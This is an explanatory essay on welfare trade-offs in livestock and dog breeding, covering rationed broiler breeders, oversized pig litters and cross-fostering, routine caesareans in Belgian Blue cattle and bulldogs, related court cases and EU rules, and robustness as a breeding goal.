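Bohmanova (2005) compared the official US ratings of the most and least heat-tolerant bulls. The tolerant bulls were rated 1,124 kg lower for milk, but their daughters had a pregnancy rate 1.6 percentage points higher and stayed productive for about a month longer. The tolerant bulls scored 984 on the Holstein Association's overall index, which also counts traits other than milk, and the sensitive ones scored 948, so by that measure the tolerant bulls' other advantages made up for their lower milk rating.

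## Rationed broiler parents and fostered piglets

Farmers have to keep a broiler cool for only about six weeks before slaughter. Its parents, known as broiler breeders, carry the same genes for appetite and growth, but they don't mature until they are 18 to 24 weeks old, and must then stay fit enough to mate and lay for months. Selection for large litters has caused a related problem in pigs, as many sows now give birth to more piglets than they have teats. In both cases, the farmer makes money from the growth or number of the offspring, but the parents need special management to cope with the selected trait.

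### What free feeding does to broiler breeders

*Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) describes an experiment in which three types of breeder could eat as much as they wanted. Nearly 40% of the conventional breeders had died by 40 weeks of age, and the group laid few eggs, many of them defective.

The poultry scientist P. M. Hocking explained the causes in a 2003 paper that Newman, a High Court judge, quoted at length in a ruling on the practice. Free-fed hens die mostly of heart and circulatory failure, and farmers have to cull many free-fed males for lameness. Free feeding also upsets ovulation. A hen should release one yolk a day, but a free-fed breeder often releases two or more close together. These yolks can end up in the same shell or in badly formed shells, and such eggs seldom hatch. Males that grow too large have trouble mating.

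Farmers prevent all this with a ration that depends on the bird's age. *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* (Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 2014) followed the breeding company's guidelines for the Ross 308. The chicks ate freely for a week, then got a measured amount each morning, which rose from 26 g to 44 g a day by the start of the fifth week. Farmers aim for a recommended growth curve that brings the hen to about 2.1 kg at 20 to 22 weeks, when longer days prompt her to start laying. Her chicks will reach 2 kg in about 40 days. She gets more feed once she is laying, but still not as much as she wants.

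*Effect of early photostimulation at 15-weeks of age and everyday spin feeding* reports that the recommended weights have stayed the same for 50 years while the birds' potential for growth has risen. Farmers have therefore had to ration feed more tightly to hold the birds to those weights, so a young hen's weight doesn't show that she needs a stricter diet than her ancestors did. Rationing also weakens natural selection against the birds least able to survive unrestricted growth.

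### How hungry the birds are

Estimates of the ration vary with the birds' age and with which free-fed birds they are compared to. Dixon and colleagues put it at about a third of what the birds would eat freely, and *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* gives 20 to 25% for the rearing period. Hocking's figures imply about 25% at 10 to 12 weeks, when the restriction is most severe. But he thought this comparison misleading, because free-fed birds of the same age are much bigger. Compared with free-fed birds of the same weight, the rationed birds ate 45% as much at the lowest point.

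If a rationed hen gets 50 g a day, these two percentages mean that a free-fed hen of her age eats 200 g and one of her weight eats about 111 g. The second comparison is a fairer measure of what her present body could use. But Hocking also reported that a rationed bird's motivation to feed depends largely on how small she is relative to her potential, so the first comparison matters too.

In the trial by Dixon and colleagues, birds on the commercial ration finished the day's food within 15 minutes. Earlier experimenters had measured birds' motivation to eat by making them peck a key for food and raising the number of pecks needed for each reward. Rationed birds were 3.6 times as motivated as free-fed birds that had gone 72 hours without food. The result is open to doubt, because hungry birds peck more anyway and the sight of food may increase their appetite.

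Dixon and colleagues therefore tested whether birds would work to reach a place where they could search for food but never find any. They fed 60 young hens either the commercial ration, twice that amount or three times that amount, which was close to free feeding. Each hen had to wade through a runway of water to reach a platform covered in wood shavings. Over eight tests, the researchers lengthened the runway from 0.5 to 4 m and raised the water above the height of the hens' legs. Hens on the commercial ration crossed in more tests, crossed faster and spent longer scratching and pecking in the shavings than hens fed more.

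The better-fed hens were heavier, and heavy birds may wade more slowly and forage less even when equally hungry, so weight could explain part of the difference. Weight is less likely to explain the key-pecking result, and the two experiments together make a good case that rationed hens are very hungry.

Hocking defended rationing on several grounds. Rationed birds keep gaining weight, so he would not call them starving. Signs of stress in their blood rose in many experiments but not in all, and their immune function was generally at least as good as that of free-fed birds. He also cited an experiment with seven groups, fed amounts ranging from severe restriction to free feeding. The share of time spent drinking, feeding, foraging and pecking at spots combined was similar in all seven, and close to the share feral fowl spend foraging. This suggests that hungry birds find an outlet for the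 urge to forage. But the total doesn't distinguish eating from pecking at a bare spot, so it can't show that the birds are content.

The European Food Safety Authority has since taken a firmer position in *Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), which lists prolonged hunger among the main welfare problems of breeders and recommends avoiding feed restriction. According to the Authority's later opinion on turkeys, farmers don't ration young turkeys or laying turkey hens, and they give breeding males at least 80% of what they would eat. Heavy poultry can therefore breed without such severe rations, though turkey males don't have to mate, since farmers inseminate the hens artificially.

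### Changing the food or changing the bird

The geneticist R. C. Roberts made an early case for rationing, based on his work on mice selected for body weight. Mice selected for fast early growth need large appetites. Their appetites don't shrink to match when lean growth slows, so the older animals get fat. Roberts thought this fatness largely explained why big mice, especially females, bred poorly, although inbreeding might contribute. He thought separating the various effects genetically would be difficult and inefficient, and suggested restricting the selected animals' food instead.

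Broiler parents support his diagnosis, because birds with the same genes ovulate normally when they get less food. His remedy is also cheap. But he was comparing the efficiency of two methods and did not consider hunger. The ration also doesn't change the genes, so if selection for growth continues, each generation will need a stricter ration.

A farmer could also fill the birds up with poorer food. *'Freedom from hunger' and preventing obesity* (2009) discusses the choice between less food and poorer food. Suppose a hen gets 40 g a day but would eat 120 g. The farmer could add 80 g of energy-free filler to her ration. Her meal would be three times as large and take longer to eat, but she would still get only a third of the energy she wanted. Whether this helps depends on how much of her hunger comes from an empty gut and how much from being far below her potential weight.

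The evidence for bulky diets is mixed. The study of early photostimulation mentioned above cites findings that these diets can make the flock's weights more even and give similar egg production, but it associates both kinds of restriction with poor welfare. In a 2002 review that Newman also quoted, J. A. Mench found that diluted feed and appetite-suppressing drugs had not controlled weight satisfactorily and did not necessarily improve welfare. Researchers are still testing bulky diets, as in *Impact of feeding a high fiber diet and roughage*, a study of young hens from a fast-growing line.

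Changing the bird looks more promising. The other two types in the free-feeding experiment were dwarfs. One was a commercial line whose chicks farmers raise for Label Rouge, a French label for slow-growing chicken. The other was an experimental heavy line that breeders had selected for health and reproduction, accepting somewhat less growth. Both survived and reproduced acceptably when fed freely, although the heavy dwarfs laid 10 to 20% fewer eggs. To make up for that loss, a company would need 11 to 25% more hens.

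Dwarf mothers can still have large chicks. The usual dwarf gene is recessive and lies on a sex chromosome that a hen passes only to her sons. If she mates with a normal male, her daughters don't inherit the gene, and her sons have one normal copy, which is enough for nearly normal growth. Hocking reported that dwarf hens were about a third smaller than normal ones and needed less severe rationing. Their mates carry the genes for full growth and still need rationing.

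Dwarfing doesn't always remove the signs of hunger either. In another comparison that Riber and Wurtz describe, conventional breeders and heavy dwarfs both spent 10 to 13% of their time pecking at the empty feeder, compared with 4% for a slow-growing dwarf line. Hocking hoped instead to select hens that release only one yolk a day, so that farmers could feed them more. That might solve the egg problem, but the extra food would still make the hens heavier and strain their hearts and legs.

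Raising slower-growing broilers would help both generations. Nielsen and colleagues recommend that broilers grow no more than 50 g a day. At that rate a chick takes about 49 days to reach 2.5 kg, while a typical fast-growing bird, gaining 63 g a day, takes about 39. A barn would therefore produce about a fifth fewer birds a year, ignoring the gaps between flocks.

This cost applies to many broilers for each parent that benefits. Dixon and colleagues estimate that the UK has 7.5 million broiler breeders at any one time, and the country reared about 810 million broilers in 2002. The figures are from different years, but they imply roughly a hundred broilers a year for every breeder. Slowing the growth of all broilers just so their parents could be fed without rationing would therefore be expensive, which helps explain why rationing has lasted. Slower growth is easier to justify if we also count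 the better legs and lower mortality of the broilers themselves.

### The court case

Compassion in World Farming, a British campaign group, challenged the practice in the English courts. A 1998 EU directive required farmers to give animals enough food to keep them healthy and satisfy their nutritional needs. The English regulations added that the food must be enough "to promote a positive state of wellbeing". The group argued that chronically hungry birds could not be in such a state, and that the government was wrong to refuse to prosecute farmers who rationed them. It also argued that the regulations weakened the directive by requiring farmers only to take "all reasonable steps". It did not ask the court to order free feeding, because that would harm the birds in other ways.

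Newman rejected both arguments in 2003. He accepted that intensive farming was lawful, and asked whether rationing struck the best balance between hunger and the diseases that come with free feeding. He thought a bird's appetite was a poor guide to how much food it needs. The birds gained weight and their basic bodily functions seemed sound, so he found too little evidence that hunger compromised their wellbeing.

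The group appealed only on the feeding argument. By then the government accepted that the birds could be chronically hungry and that this harmed their welfare, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the case in 2004. According to the summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the judges held that farmers did not break the rules by giving the birds a diet sufficient for health and nutrition, since more food would tend to harm them. The judges said that changing the type of chicken might be desirable, but was a question of policy and would need different legislation.

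In *The reality gap lives on*, Bates (2023) criticises the courts for comparing ways of feeding a fast-growing bird without asking whether farmers should keep such a bird. Sedley, one of the appeal judges, had similar doubts. He accepted that the low level of feeding distressed the birds, and suggested that a court might one day have to decide whether a farmer could use the bird's genotype as a defence.

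The criticism is central to the case. The judges were right to prefer rationing as the lesser harm if the bird's genes are fixed, but much of the hunger is avoidable if farmers can choose another bird. The courts had some excuse for not considering that choice, because the regulations dealt with genotype in a separate paragraph, and the leading appeal judge said that the group had dropped the genotype argument in the High Court.

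### More piglets than teats

A sow has 12 to 16 teats that give milk, according to Houben, Tobias and Holstege (2017), in *The effect of double nursing*, and highly prolific sows bear more live piglets than that. *Providing supplementary, artificial milk for large litters during lactation* explains that milk is also limited, because a sow gives more when more piglets demand it, but only up to a maximum that has not risen in proportion to litter size. Each piglet therefore gets less milk. More piglets die before weaning, the rest grow more slowly, and the sow loses more weight.

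Some of the harm happens before or during birth, and the farmer cannot undo it by managing the piglets' milk afterwards. *Are Larger Litters a Concern for Piglet Survival* describes how crowding in the womb makes birth weights more uneven, and how piglets in large litters risk running short of oxygen during birth.

The simplest remedy is cross-fostering. The farmer lets the newborn piglets drink colostrum, the early milk that supplies antibodies, then counts each sow's working teats and moves piglets from sows with too many to sows with spare teats, usually within a day or two of birth. Piglet size also matters, because small piglets compete harder when their litter-mates are large.

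Studies disagree on how well fostered piglets do. *Blood-glucose levels in newborn piglets* found lower mortality among them but cites another study that found a higher risk. Farmers don't choose which piglets to foster at random. They may move the weakest ones, which would make fostering look harmful. They may also give fostered piglets extra care, as happened with sick piglets in the first study, and this would make fostering look helpful. To measure the effect of fostering, researchers would have to choose at random which of several similar piglets to move.

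A large litter can catch up with enough help. In *Large litters have a detrimental impact on litter performance*, large litters did worse than others in early lactation. The researchers then moved piglets between sows and gave every litter artificial milk, and by weaning they found no significant difference. A farmer who looked only at the weaning figures would not know that the sows had differed.

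Cross-fostering works only while the herd as a whole has enough teats. Suppose ten sows with 14 teats each give birth in the same week. They have 140 teats, so if 170 piglets are born alive, 30 will be left over however the farmer arranges them. Some farms leave the extra piglets with the sows. Rech, Pizzatto and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-fostering with up to two surplus piglets relative to sow functional teats*, tried this with 201 sows. Piglets from litters that had two more piglets than functional teats tended to have less antibody from colostrum in their blood.

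### Nurse sows and artificial milk

The 30 piglets in the example could go to two nurse sows, with two piglets left over. A nurse sow raises another litter after her own. In the one-step method, she weans her own piglets and then takes a litter of surplus newborns. In the two-step method, she takes piglets that are about a week old, and their mother takes the newborns. The two-step method matches the piglets' age more closely to the stage of the sow's milk.

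If piglets suckle for 28 days, a one-step nurse sow spends 56 days nursing instead of 28. With two steps, the sow that has weaned her own litter nurses week-old piglets for another 21 days, for a total of 49. The mother of those piglets nurses them for 7 days and the newborns for 28, for a total of 35. Both methods add 28 sow-days for each extra litter, but the two-step method divides them between two sows. On many farms, the sow spends this time in a farrowing crate, where she can stand up and lie down but can't turn round. Nurse sows also disrupt the schedule of farms that keep sows in batches, and can pass diseases from one batch to the next.

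Artificial milk spares the nurse sow but feeds the piglets less well. *Welfare of pigs on farm*, another opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment in which Kobek-Kjeldager and colleagues sorted day-old piglets into litters of 14 or 17 and gave some litters milk in cups. More piglets died in the larger litters, with or without cups. The larger piglets drank most of the artificial milk, and piglets that already had a teat used it as a supplement, so the cups did little for the small piglets that most needed them.

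Farmers can also take surplus piglets from the sow and raise them entirely on artificial milk. These piglets rub and push at each other's bellies as they would at an udder, which stresses the group. They rest for shorter periods and grow more slowly than piglets that stay with a sow.

### Counting piglets on day five

Danish pig breeders tackled the cause more directly by changing their goal from the number of piglets born to the number alive on day five. Suppose one sow has 20 piglets per litter and 75% survive to day five, while another has 17 and 90% survive. The second sow ranks higher under the new goal because she averages 15.3 live piglets on day five, against 15 for the first. She also loses 1.7 piglets per litter instead of 5.

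The new goal gives breeders a reason to improve survival, but it doesn't limit litter size. A sow with 22 piglets and 75% survival would have 16.5 alive on day five and rank above both of the others, despite losing more piglets than either. All three sows would have more piglets than a sow with 14 teats could feed. The count also leaves out deaths after day five.

Fostering can also distort breeding records. If farmers even out the litters on the first day and credit each sow with the piglets she is nursing, every sow may be recorded with about 14, just as every Belgian Blue cow with a planned caesarean gets the same calving score. Crediting piglets to their birth mother preserves the differences in litter size, but the survival of her fostered piglets then depends partly on another sow's milk. Breeders need to record both the birth mother and the nurse to separate their effects.

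Under the Danish goal, the figures that breeders select on at least reflect some of the harm from large litters. Breeding companies could do something similar for broilers by giving some relatives of their selection candidates larger rations and choosing families that stay healthy and fertile. Some of the test birds would suffer the heart failure and lameness that rationing now prevents, so the companies would have to weigh that harm against the hunger of millions of breeding birds.

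## Caesarean birth in Belgian Blue cattle and flat-faced dogs

Belgian Blue farmers usually arrange a caesarean because they expect the calf to be too big for the cow's pelvis. Many breeders of bulldogs and other flat-faced dogs rely on the same operation.

### A bigger calf and a smaller pelvis

Myostatin is a protein that limits muscle growth. Belgian Blues lack eleven letters of DNA in the gene for it, so their myostatin doesn't work and they develop many more muscle fibres before birth. Full double muscling requires two copies of the faulty gene. *Balancing Selection of a Frame-Shift Mutation in the MRC2 Gene* reports that the deletion is fixed in the breed, meaning every purebred animal has two copies, and that breeders are still selecting for other genes that add muscle.

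The extra muscle comes with a smaller skeleton. Fiems cites studies in which the pelvic opening of double-muscled cows was 6 to 10% smaller than that of ordinary cows. At a cow's first calving, a Belgian Blue calf weighs 9.0% as much as its mother, compared with 7.5% for a Holstein calf. At later calvings the figures are 8.3% and 6.5%. Relative to its mother, a Belgian Blue calf is therefore 20 to 28% heavier than a Holstein calf.

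*Relationship between dam and calf characteristics with regard to dystocia* (Fiems, de Campeneere and colleagues, 2001) analysed 493 single births in one research herd, 89.5% of them by caesarean. Cows that calved without surgery were on average 55 kg heavier and 14 months older than the others, and their calves were 4 kg lighter. But the two groups overlapped too much for a cow's weight, age and number of calvings to predict whether she would have surgery. *Challenges towards natural calving in double-muscled cattle in the Netherlands* (Huijbregts) puts the caesarean rate in Dutch double-muscled cattle at over 90%.

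These figures may include caesareans that were not needed. In the research herd, vets delivered 40% of the calves weighing 30 kg or less by caesarean, even though these calves were about 20 kg lighter than average.

### The planned operation

Caesareans are difficult to time in double-muscled cows because labour is slow and its signs are faint. Imschoot (1997), in *Monitoring the pre-parturition period to determine the optimal time for caesarean section*, recommended watching for relaxed pelvic ligaments and changes in body temperature, then operating early in labour. The vet usually numbs the cow's left flank and takes the calf out through it while she stands.

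Early surgery is good for the calf. Fiems reports that calves delivered this way are vigorous, have blood acidity close to that of calves born easily, and absorb antibodies from colostrum normally. A calf is more likely to be short of oxygen if someone tries to pull it out by force before the surgery.

The effects on the cow are less clear. Kolkman, Aerts and colleagues (2010) watched 17 Belgian Blue cows that had caesareans and 13 that calved naturally. On the first day, the caesarean group ate and ruminated less and changed posture more often. Kolkman and colleagues described the differences as subtle and short-lived, but the caesarean cows still reacted more to pressure on the left flank after two weeks. The cows were not assigned to surgery at random, and 30 animals are too few to detect rare complications.

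Surgery also makes it harder for the cow to conceive again. Scar tissue can interfere with the ovaries or the womb, and may make a later pregnancy more likely to fail. In a field study that Fiems cites, Belgian Blues averaged 435 days between calvings, compared with 393 for dairy cows. Surgery probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because Belgian Blue bulls have poorer semen than Holstein bulls and double-muscled cows lose more embryos.

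### Why the carcass pays for surgery

Fiems compares Belgian Blue bulls with and without double muscling, all weighing 600 kg at slaughter.

| | Double-muscled | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Carcass | 420 kg | 384 kg |
| Total meat | 319 kg | 250 kg |
| Roasts and steaks | 171 kg | 123 kg |
| Cheaper cuts | 148 kg | 127 kg |

If a butcher pays €5 per kilogram for the ordinary carcass, it costs him €1,920. At the price this works out to per kilogram of saleable meat, the double-muscled carcass is worth about €2,450. The extra €530 could cover a caesarean and some lost fertility, before counting the larger share of expensive cuts. But some of it would have to pay for richer feed and more careful housing, since double-muscled cattle have smaller guts, hearts and lungs.

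Huijbregts found that money could hardly be the main reason for Dutch farmers to breed for natural calving, and 72% of them preferred caesareans. They worried most about the uncertainty of natural births. A planned operation has a predictable cost, while a farmer can lose both cow and calf in a failed natural birth. Huijbregts estimated that farmers could afford a goal of 50% natural births only once they had more experience with them.

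### Caesareans in dogs

Bulldog puppies have broad heads and shoulders, and their mothers have narrow hips. In *Humans are not unique*, a review of difficult births across mammals, Grunstra (2026) attributes the high caesarean rates of flat-faced dogs and cats to their relatively broad skulls. Small litters add to the risk, because each puppy tends to be larger.

Caesarean rates vary widely between breeds. *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* surveyed owners of three flat-faced breeds and covered 275 bitches that had been bred from. *Incidence and concomitant factors of cesarean sections in the bitch* used a questionnaire and gave rates for breeds with at least 20 litters. *Prevalence of cesarean sections in swiss Bernese Mountain Dogs* (Schrank, Sozzi and Mollo, 2022) covered litters born between 2001 and 2020.

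| Breed | Sample | Caesareans |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 87 bitches | 42.5% of bitches, at least once |
| French Bulldog | 79 bitches | 43.0% of bitches, at least once |
| Pug | 109 bitches | 14.7% of bitches, at least once |
| Norwich Terrier | 20 or more litters | 51.6% of litters |
| Bernese Mountain Dog | 1,127 litters | 30.4% of litters |
| Gordon Setter | 20 or more litters | 4.8% of litters |

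The first three figures are not directly comparable with the others. A bitch with several litters could need surgery for any of them, so the rate per litter in the flat-faced breeds was probably lower. Owners who answer a survey may also have had unusual experiences.

Norwich Terriers and Bernese Mountain Dogs don't have flat faces, so skull shape can't be the only cause of caesareans in dogs. In the questionnaire study, Bernese litters averaged 8.5 puppies when the birth went normally and 5.6 when it ended in a caesarean. For Newfoundlands, the averages were 6.8 and 2.4.

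Only 2.0% of the caesareans in the Swiss Bernese were planned, so the breed's caesarean rate mostly reflects births that had gone wrong. The owner survey did not separate planned operations from emergencies. *Impact of decision to delivery time of fetal mortality* separated them at a referral hospital, where 23 of 59 caesareans in flat-faced breeds were planned. A referral hospital sees an unusual mix of cases, but if planned surgery is anywhere near as common elsewhere, the total caesarean rate for Bulldogs overstates how often their births are obstructed.

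For comparison, *Parameters in Canines After Cesarean Sections* reports that about 5 to 16% of bitches have difficult births, and that 60 to 80% of these births end in surgery. This implies that 3 to 13% of bitches have a caesarean because of a difficult birth.

Dog breeders have good reason to plan caesareans. *Dead or Alive?* reports that emergency caesareans can kill up to 20% of the puppies and 1% of the mothers. But in dogs, as in Belgian Blues, routine surgery hides which mothers could have given birth unaided.

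### How surgery relaxes selection

Before caesareans were safe, obstructed births killed cows and calves, which kept removing genes for narrow pelvises and very large calves from the herd. Breeders could select for muscle, but they lost more animals as their cattle became more muscular.

A caesarean saves the cow and her calf, and both may pass on the narrow pelvis and heavy muscle to their offspring. A breeder can then choose even more muscular parents without losing more animals, and the next generation will need surgery more often.

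Caesareans remove the penalty for difficult births, but a population will evolve larger young or narrower pelvises only if something else favours those traits. Breeders do this in cattle by selecting for muscle, and natural selection might do it in people.

### The cliff-edge model

Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed this explanation for human birth in 2016. As Grunstra explains it, larger babies are healthier and survive better, while a narrower pelvis may better support the organs above it. Fitness therefore rises as the baby gets larger relative to the birth canal, then drops sharply once the baby no longer fits. Because babies and pelvises vary, even a population near the best average will always have some babies too large for their mothers' birth canals.

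A simplified version shows how this works. Let $x$ be the baby's size relative to the birth canal, in standard deviations from the starting average, and let $c$ be the point where it no longer fits:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 + bx & \text{if } x < c \\ 0 & \text{if } x \geq c \end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is fitness and $b$ is the advantage of being one standard deviation larger. If 3% of births are obstructed, $c$ is 1.88, and selection for larger babies balances the losses beyond the edge when $b$ is about 0.08. An advantage of about 8% per standard deviation is therefore enough to keep obstructed births at 3% indefinitely.

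If surgery saves every mother and baby, only the advantage of size remains. With a heritability of 0.3, average size rises by about 0.3 × 0.08, or 0.024, standard deviations per generation. After ten generations, about 5% of births would be obstructed instead of 3%.

Livestock breeders can select much more strongly. If they choose parents that average one standard deviation above the mean for the same trait, the average would rise by 0.3 standard deviations per generation, and after ten generations 87% of births would be obstructed. These numbers are invented, and the result is close to the Belgian Blue rate only by coincidence. But they suggest that natural selection has little effect compared with deliberate selection for muscle.

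Grunstra's evidence from wild mammals supports the part of the model that explains why difficult births persist. Difficult births occur in 16 of the 19 orders of placental mammals. They caused 16% of adult female deaths during the breeding season in one wild colony of fur seals, and nearly one in ten wild spotted hyenas is thought to die giving birth for the first time. Japanese macaque babies also fit tightly through the birth canal, but no mother died in childbirth over 27 years in a semi-free-ranging group with 112 females.

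Critics doubt that evolution explains much of obstructed labour in humans. *The Dual Burden of Malnutrition Increases the Risk of Cesarean Delivery* points out that pelvis size varies widely between women with no obvious effect on how they walk, although the demands of walking were the traditional explanation for a narrow pelvis. Poor nutrition in childhood can also leave a woman with a small pelvis, and obesity can make her baby larger. Light, Virdee and colleagues (2024), in *Obstructed Labor, Evolution, and Health Disparities*, also emphasise social and economic causes alongside genetic ones. Such conditions can change the rate of obstructed labour within a generation or two without genetic change.

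The model's prediction that surgery will make obstructed labour more common is hard to test. Hospitals also perform caesareans for financial or legal reasons, so a rising caesarean rate is not evidence of a genetic shift. *'Everyone in my family has C-sections'* reports that caesareans run in American families, but relatives may share diets, hospitals and expectations about birth as well as genes for pelvis size.

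### Evidence for a genetic shift in cattle and dogs

The genetic cause of double muscling is well established, and so is breeders' selection for it. Coopman and Dewulf report in *The effect of a strict breeding strategy on overall growth* that the breed's muscularity has increased enormously in recent years, while growth has slowed and inherited disorders have become more common. Farmers began to exploit double muscling fully only once caesareans were available, so the surgery probably allowed breeders to take the trait further than they otherwise could have.

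There is much less evidence that relaxed selection has shrunk the pelvis. *Some maternal factors associated with dystocia in Belgian Blue cattle* (Murray, Cartwright and colleagues, 1999) compared seven British herds where caesareans were routine with four where cows could try to calve naturally. Cows that calved unassisted had taller pelvic openings than cows delivered by planned caesarean. But cows in the routine-caesarean herds were about ten months younger, and the pelvis grows with age. *Comparison of External and Internal Pelvic Measurements of Belgian Blue Cattle* (Murray, Cartwright and colleagues, 2002) found no significant difference in pelvic shape between Belgian and British cattle, even though caesareans were routine in all the sampled Belgian herds but not in some of the British ones.

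Neither study followed breeding values for pelvis size over time or included a control line, so neither can show a genetic decline.

Relaxed selection might also weaken a cow's ability to push. *Calving in double muscled cows*, a Dutch pilot study of 14 Improved Red and White cows, investigated why some cows failed to strain even though their calves should have fitted through the birth canal. The cows did strain once the amniotic sac appeared, and the study concluded that breeders had not accidentally selected animals that don't push. With so few cows, it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

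The evidence that surgery caused a shift is even weaker in dogs. The differences between breeds suggest that body shape and other inherited traits matter, but a single survey can't show whether Bulldogs have become less able to give birth since caesareans became common. Breeders also selected directly for flat faces, so even a proven increase in obstructed births would not show how much of the increase depended on surgery.

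### Could the animals give birth without surgery?

Double-muscled Belgian Blues have given birth naturally in the research herd and in Britain, so *Estimating internal pelvic sizes using external body measurements* is wrong to call a caesarean their only possible way of calving. But the same study found that more muscular animals have smaller pelvises, so breeders who want natural births may have to give up some muscle.

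Pelvic size varies enough for breeders to select on it. Kolkman, Hoflack and colleagues (2012) measured 507 Belgian Blues and found an average pelvic area of 288.5 cm², with a standard deviation of 60.9 cm². Cows that had calved naturally had larger pelvic openings than those that had not. Pelvic height averaged 18.8 cm, with a standard deviation of 1.9 cm. In their Dutch evaluation, Ten Napel and Bonekamp give heritabilities of 30 to 37% for internal pelvic height and width. If that range applies here, choosing parents one standard deviation above average would add about 0.6 or 0.7 cm of pelvic height per generation. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the variation comes from differences in age.

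Breeders could also select for smaller calves, though low birth weight alone won't remove the obstruction if the calf's hips and shoulders remain broad. They would need herds where cows are allowed to try calving naturally, with a vet ready to operate, so that calving records again show which cows can calve without surgery. During the change, some cows would need emergency surgery and some calves would die.

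The deletion alone may not explain why nearly all Belgian Blues calve by caesarean. *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health* cites a study in which double-muscled animals had up to 20% more calving difficulty than ordinary breeds. Calving also depends on the mother's pelvis, so the comparison with purebred Belgian Blues is only rough. Still, the other muscle genes and the routine use of surgery probably account for part of the caesarean rate, and breeders and vets can change both without removing the deletion.

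Crossbreeding avoids much of the problem. A Belgian Blue bull mated to an ordinary dairy cow passes one copy of the deletion to every calf. According to the same review, one copy adds muscle without making calving harder. Through artificial insemination, one bull can sire thousands of these calves, so farmers could get some of the extra meat with very few purebred births. Breeders must still produce the purebred bulls, and those births would usually be caesareans.

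In the owner survey, about 48% of the Bulldogs and 52% of the French Bulldogs had delivered all their litters without veterinary help, so flat-faced breeds do not always need caesareans. Breeders could favour the families of those bitches. They could also cross with a breed that has a longer muzzle and wider hips. The first crossbred puppies might have narrower heads, but their mother would still have a Bulldog's pelvis, so the full benefit would not come until her daughters gave birth.

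### Legal limits

Norway's Animal Welfare Act requires breeding to promote robust, healthy animals that function well. *To breed or not to breed that is the question* (2025) describes a 2020 lawsuit by the Norwegian Society for the Protection of Animals against the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and six breeders over Cavalier King Charles Spaniels and English Bulldogs. The case concerned the breeds' general health rather than caesareans.

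The Supreme Court of Norway's *Breeding of the Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a violation* (2023) reports that breeding Cavaliers broke the law, but breeding Bulldogs under a specific programme did not. The Norwegian Kennel Club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred* notes that the club already used the required health tests, so the ruling would change nothing for its Bulldog breeders. A Norwegian professor quoted in Science Norway's *Why Norway has banned the breeding of Cavalier King Charles Spaniels* thought the court was wrong to let Bulldog breeding continue.

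The European Union has since adopted its first common rules on dogs and cats. Deutschlandfunk's *EU-Parlament beschließt besseren Schutz für Hunde und Katzen* (2026) reports that the rules are meant to stop people breeding from animals with harmful features such as overly flat muzzles. They will also bar animals with extreme body shapes from shows, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adopts landmark rules to curb illegal pet trade, irresponsible breeding*. That could matter as much as the breeding ban, because show prizes reward breeders for exaggerating a breed's features.

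Euractiv's *Die erste EU-Verordnung zum Wohlergehen von Hunden und Katzen tritt in Kraft* reports that the regulation came into force on 30 August 2026 but will not generally apply until 31 August 2028. Its effect will depend partly on how officials define an extreme shape. According to *Genetics, conformation and welfare in dogs and cats*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Commission may add measures based on EFSA's scientific opinions.

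The regulation does not cover cattle, but the same authority has issued advice on them that has no legal force. *Welfare of beef cattle* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) recommends excluding animals with two copies of a double-muscling gene from breeding. Every purebred Belgian Blue has two copies, so farmers who followed this advice could no longer breed pure Belgian Blues in their present form. They could keep cattle with one copy, but mating two of these would still produce a double-muscled calf about one time in four.

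## Robustness as a breeding goal

Excluding one gene would end double muscling, but most weaknesses in high-output animals involve many genes with small effects. Breeders can't remove those one at a time, so they have to change what they select for. Knap's *Breeding robust pigs* (2005) proposed robustness as the new goal, defining it as a high production potential combined with resilience to stressors, which allows "unproblematic expression of a high production potential in a wide variety of environmental conditions".

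Every part of the definition rules out some animals. A hardy pig that grows slowly fails on production. A sow whose litters shrink sharply in a hot barn fails on resilience. A cow that keeps up her yield on a poor farm but goes lame is productive and steady, but fails the requirement that production be unproblematic. A company that has tested a boar's offspring on only one kind of farm can't know whether he is robust.

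Most sows have at least one problem during a breeding cycle. Knol (2013), in *Robustness in Pigs*, counted a sow as problem-free if she came into heat within seven days, conceived and stayed pregnant, had no stillborn piglets and was not culled. Only 36% of 27,781 records met this standard. The largest loss came at birth: 68% of the sows farrowed, but only 40% had every piglet born alive. Hot weather reduced the share of problem-free sows, which on Knol's trend line falls from 44% when the temperature on the day of insemination peaked at 10°C to 35% when it peaked at 30°C.

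Knol also expected a farm with 1,200 sows and four workers in 2012 to have 2,400 sows and five workers by 2022. Each worker would then look after 480 sows instead of 300, leaving less time to compensate for each sow's weaknesses.

Steady production alone does not make an animal robust. A cow on poor feed may keep up her milk yield by burning body fat, and then fail to get in calf. Her reaction norm for milk would be flat, and a breeder who looked only at milk would call her robust. On a broader view, robustness is a property of the whole animal, which must stay able to breed again when conditions get worse. A thin cow that stops cycling for a while may be coping well, because she avoids a pregnancy she might not be able to sustain.

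Canadian Poultry Magazine describes two lines of hens that both kept laying well under heat stress, though one survived better on commercial farms. A breeder using only the egg records from the heat test would have rated the two lines as equal.

Length of productive life comes closest to a single measure of robustness, because it reflects everything the animal has had to cope with. But a frail cow can live long on a farm where nothing challenges her, so breeders can only compare the lifespans of animals kept in the same conditions.

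### Selecting for health and survival directly

Breeders can add fertility, survival, sound legs and disease resistance to the index they use to rank animals. According to Rauw and Gomez-Raya, Sweden's dairy index already covered 12 traits in 1975, including fertility and stillbirths. The Nordic countries could broaden their goals early because they had national systems for recording health. The US index added length of productive life and a measure of udder health to milk yield in 1994, conformation in 2000, and fertility and calving ease in 2003.

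Pig breeders have done something similar. 3tres3's *Breeding goals (3/6)*, a statement from the Danish pig industry, describes how technicians score the legs of every breeding animal while it stands and walks. For Duroc boars, the breeding goal also includes the share of a boar's viable piglets still alive 21 days after birth.

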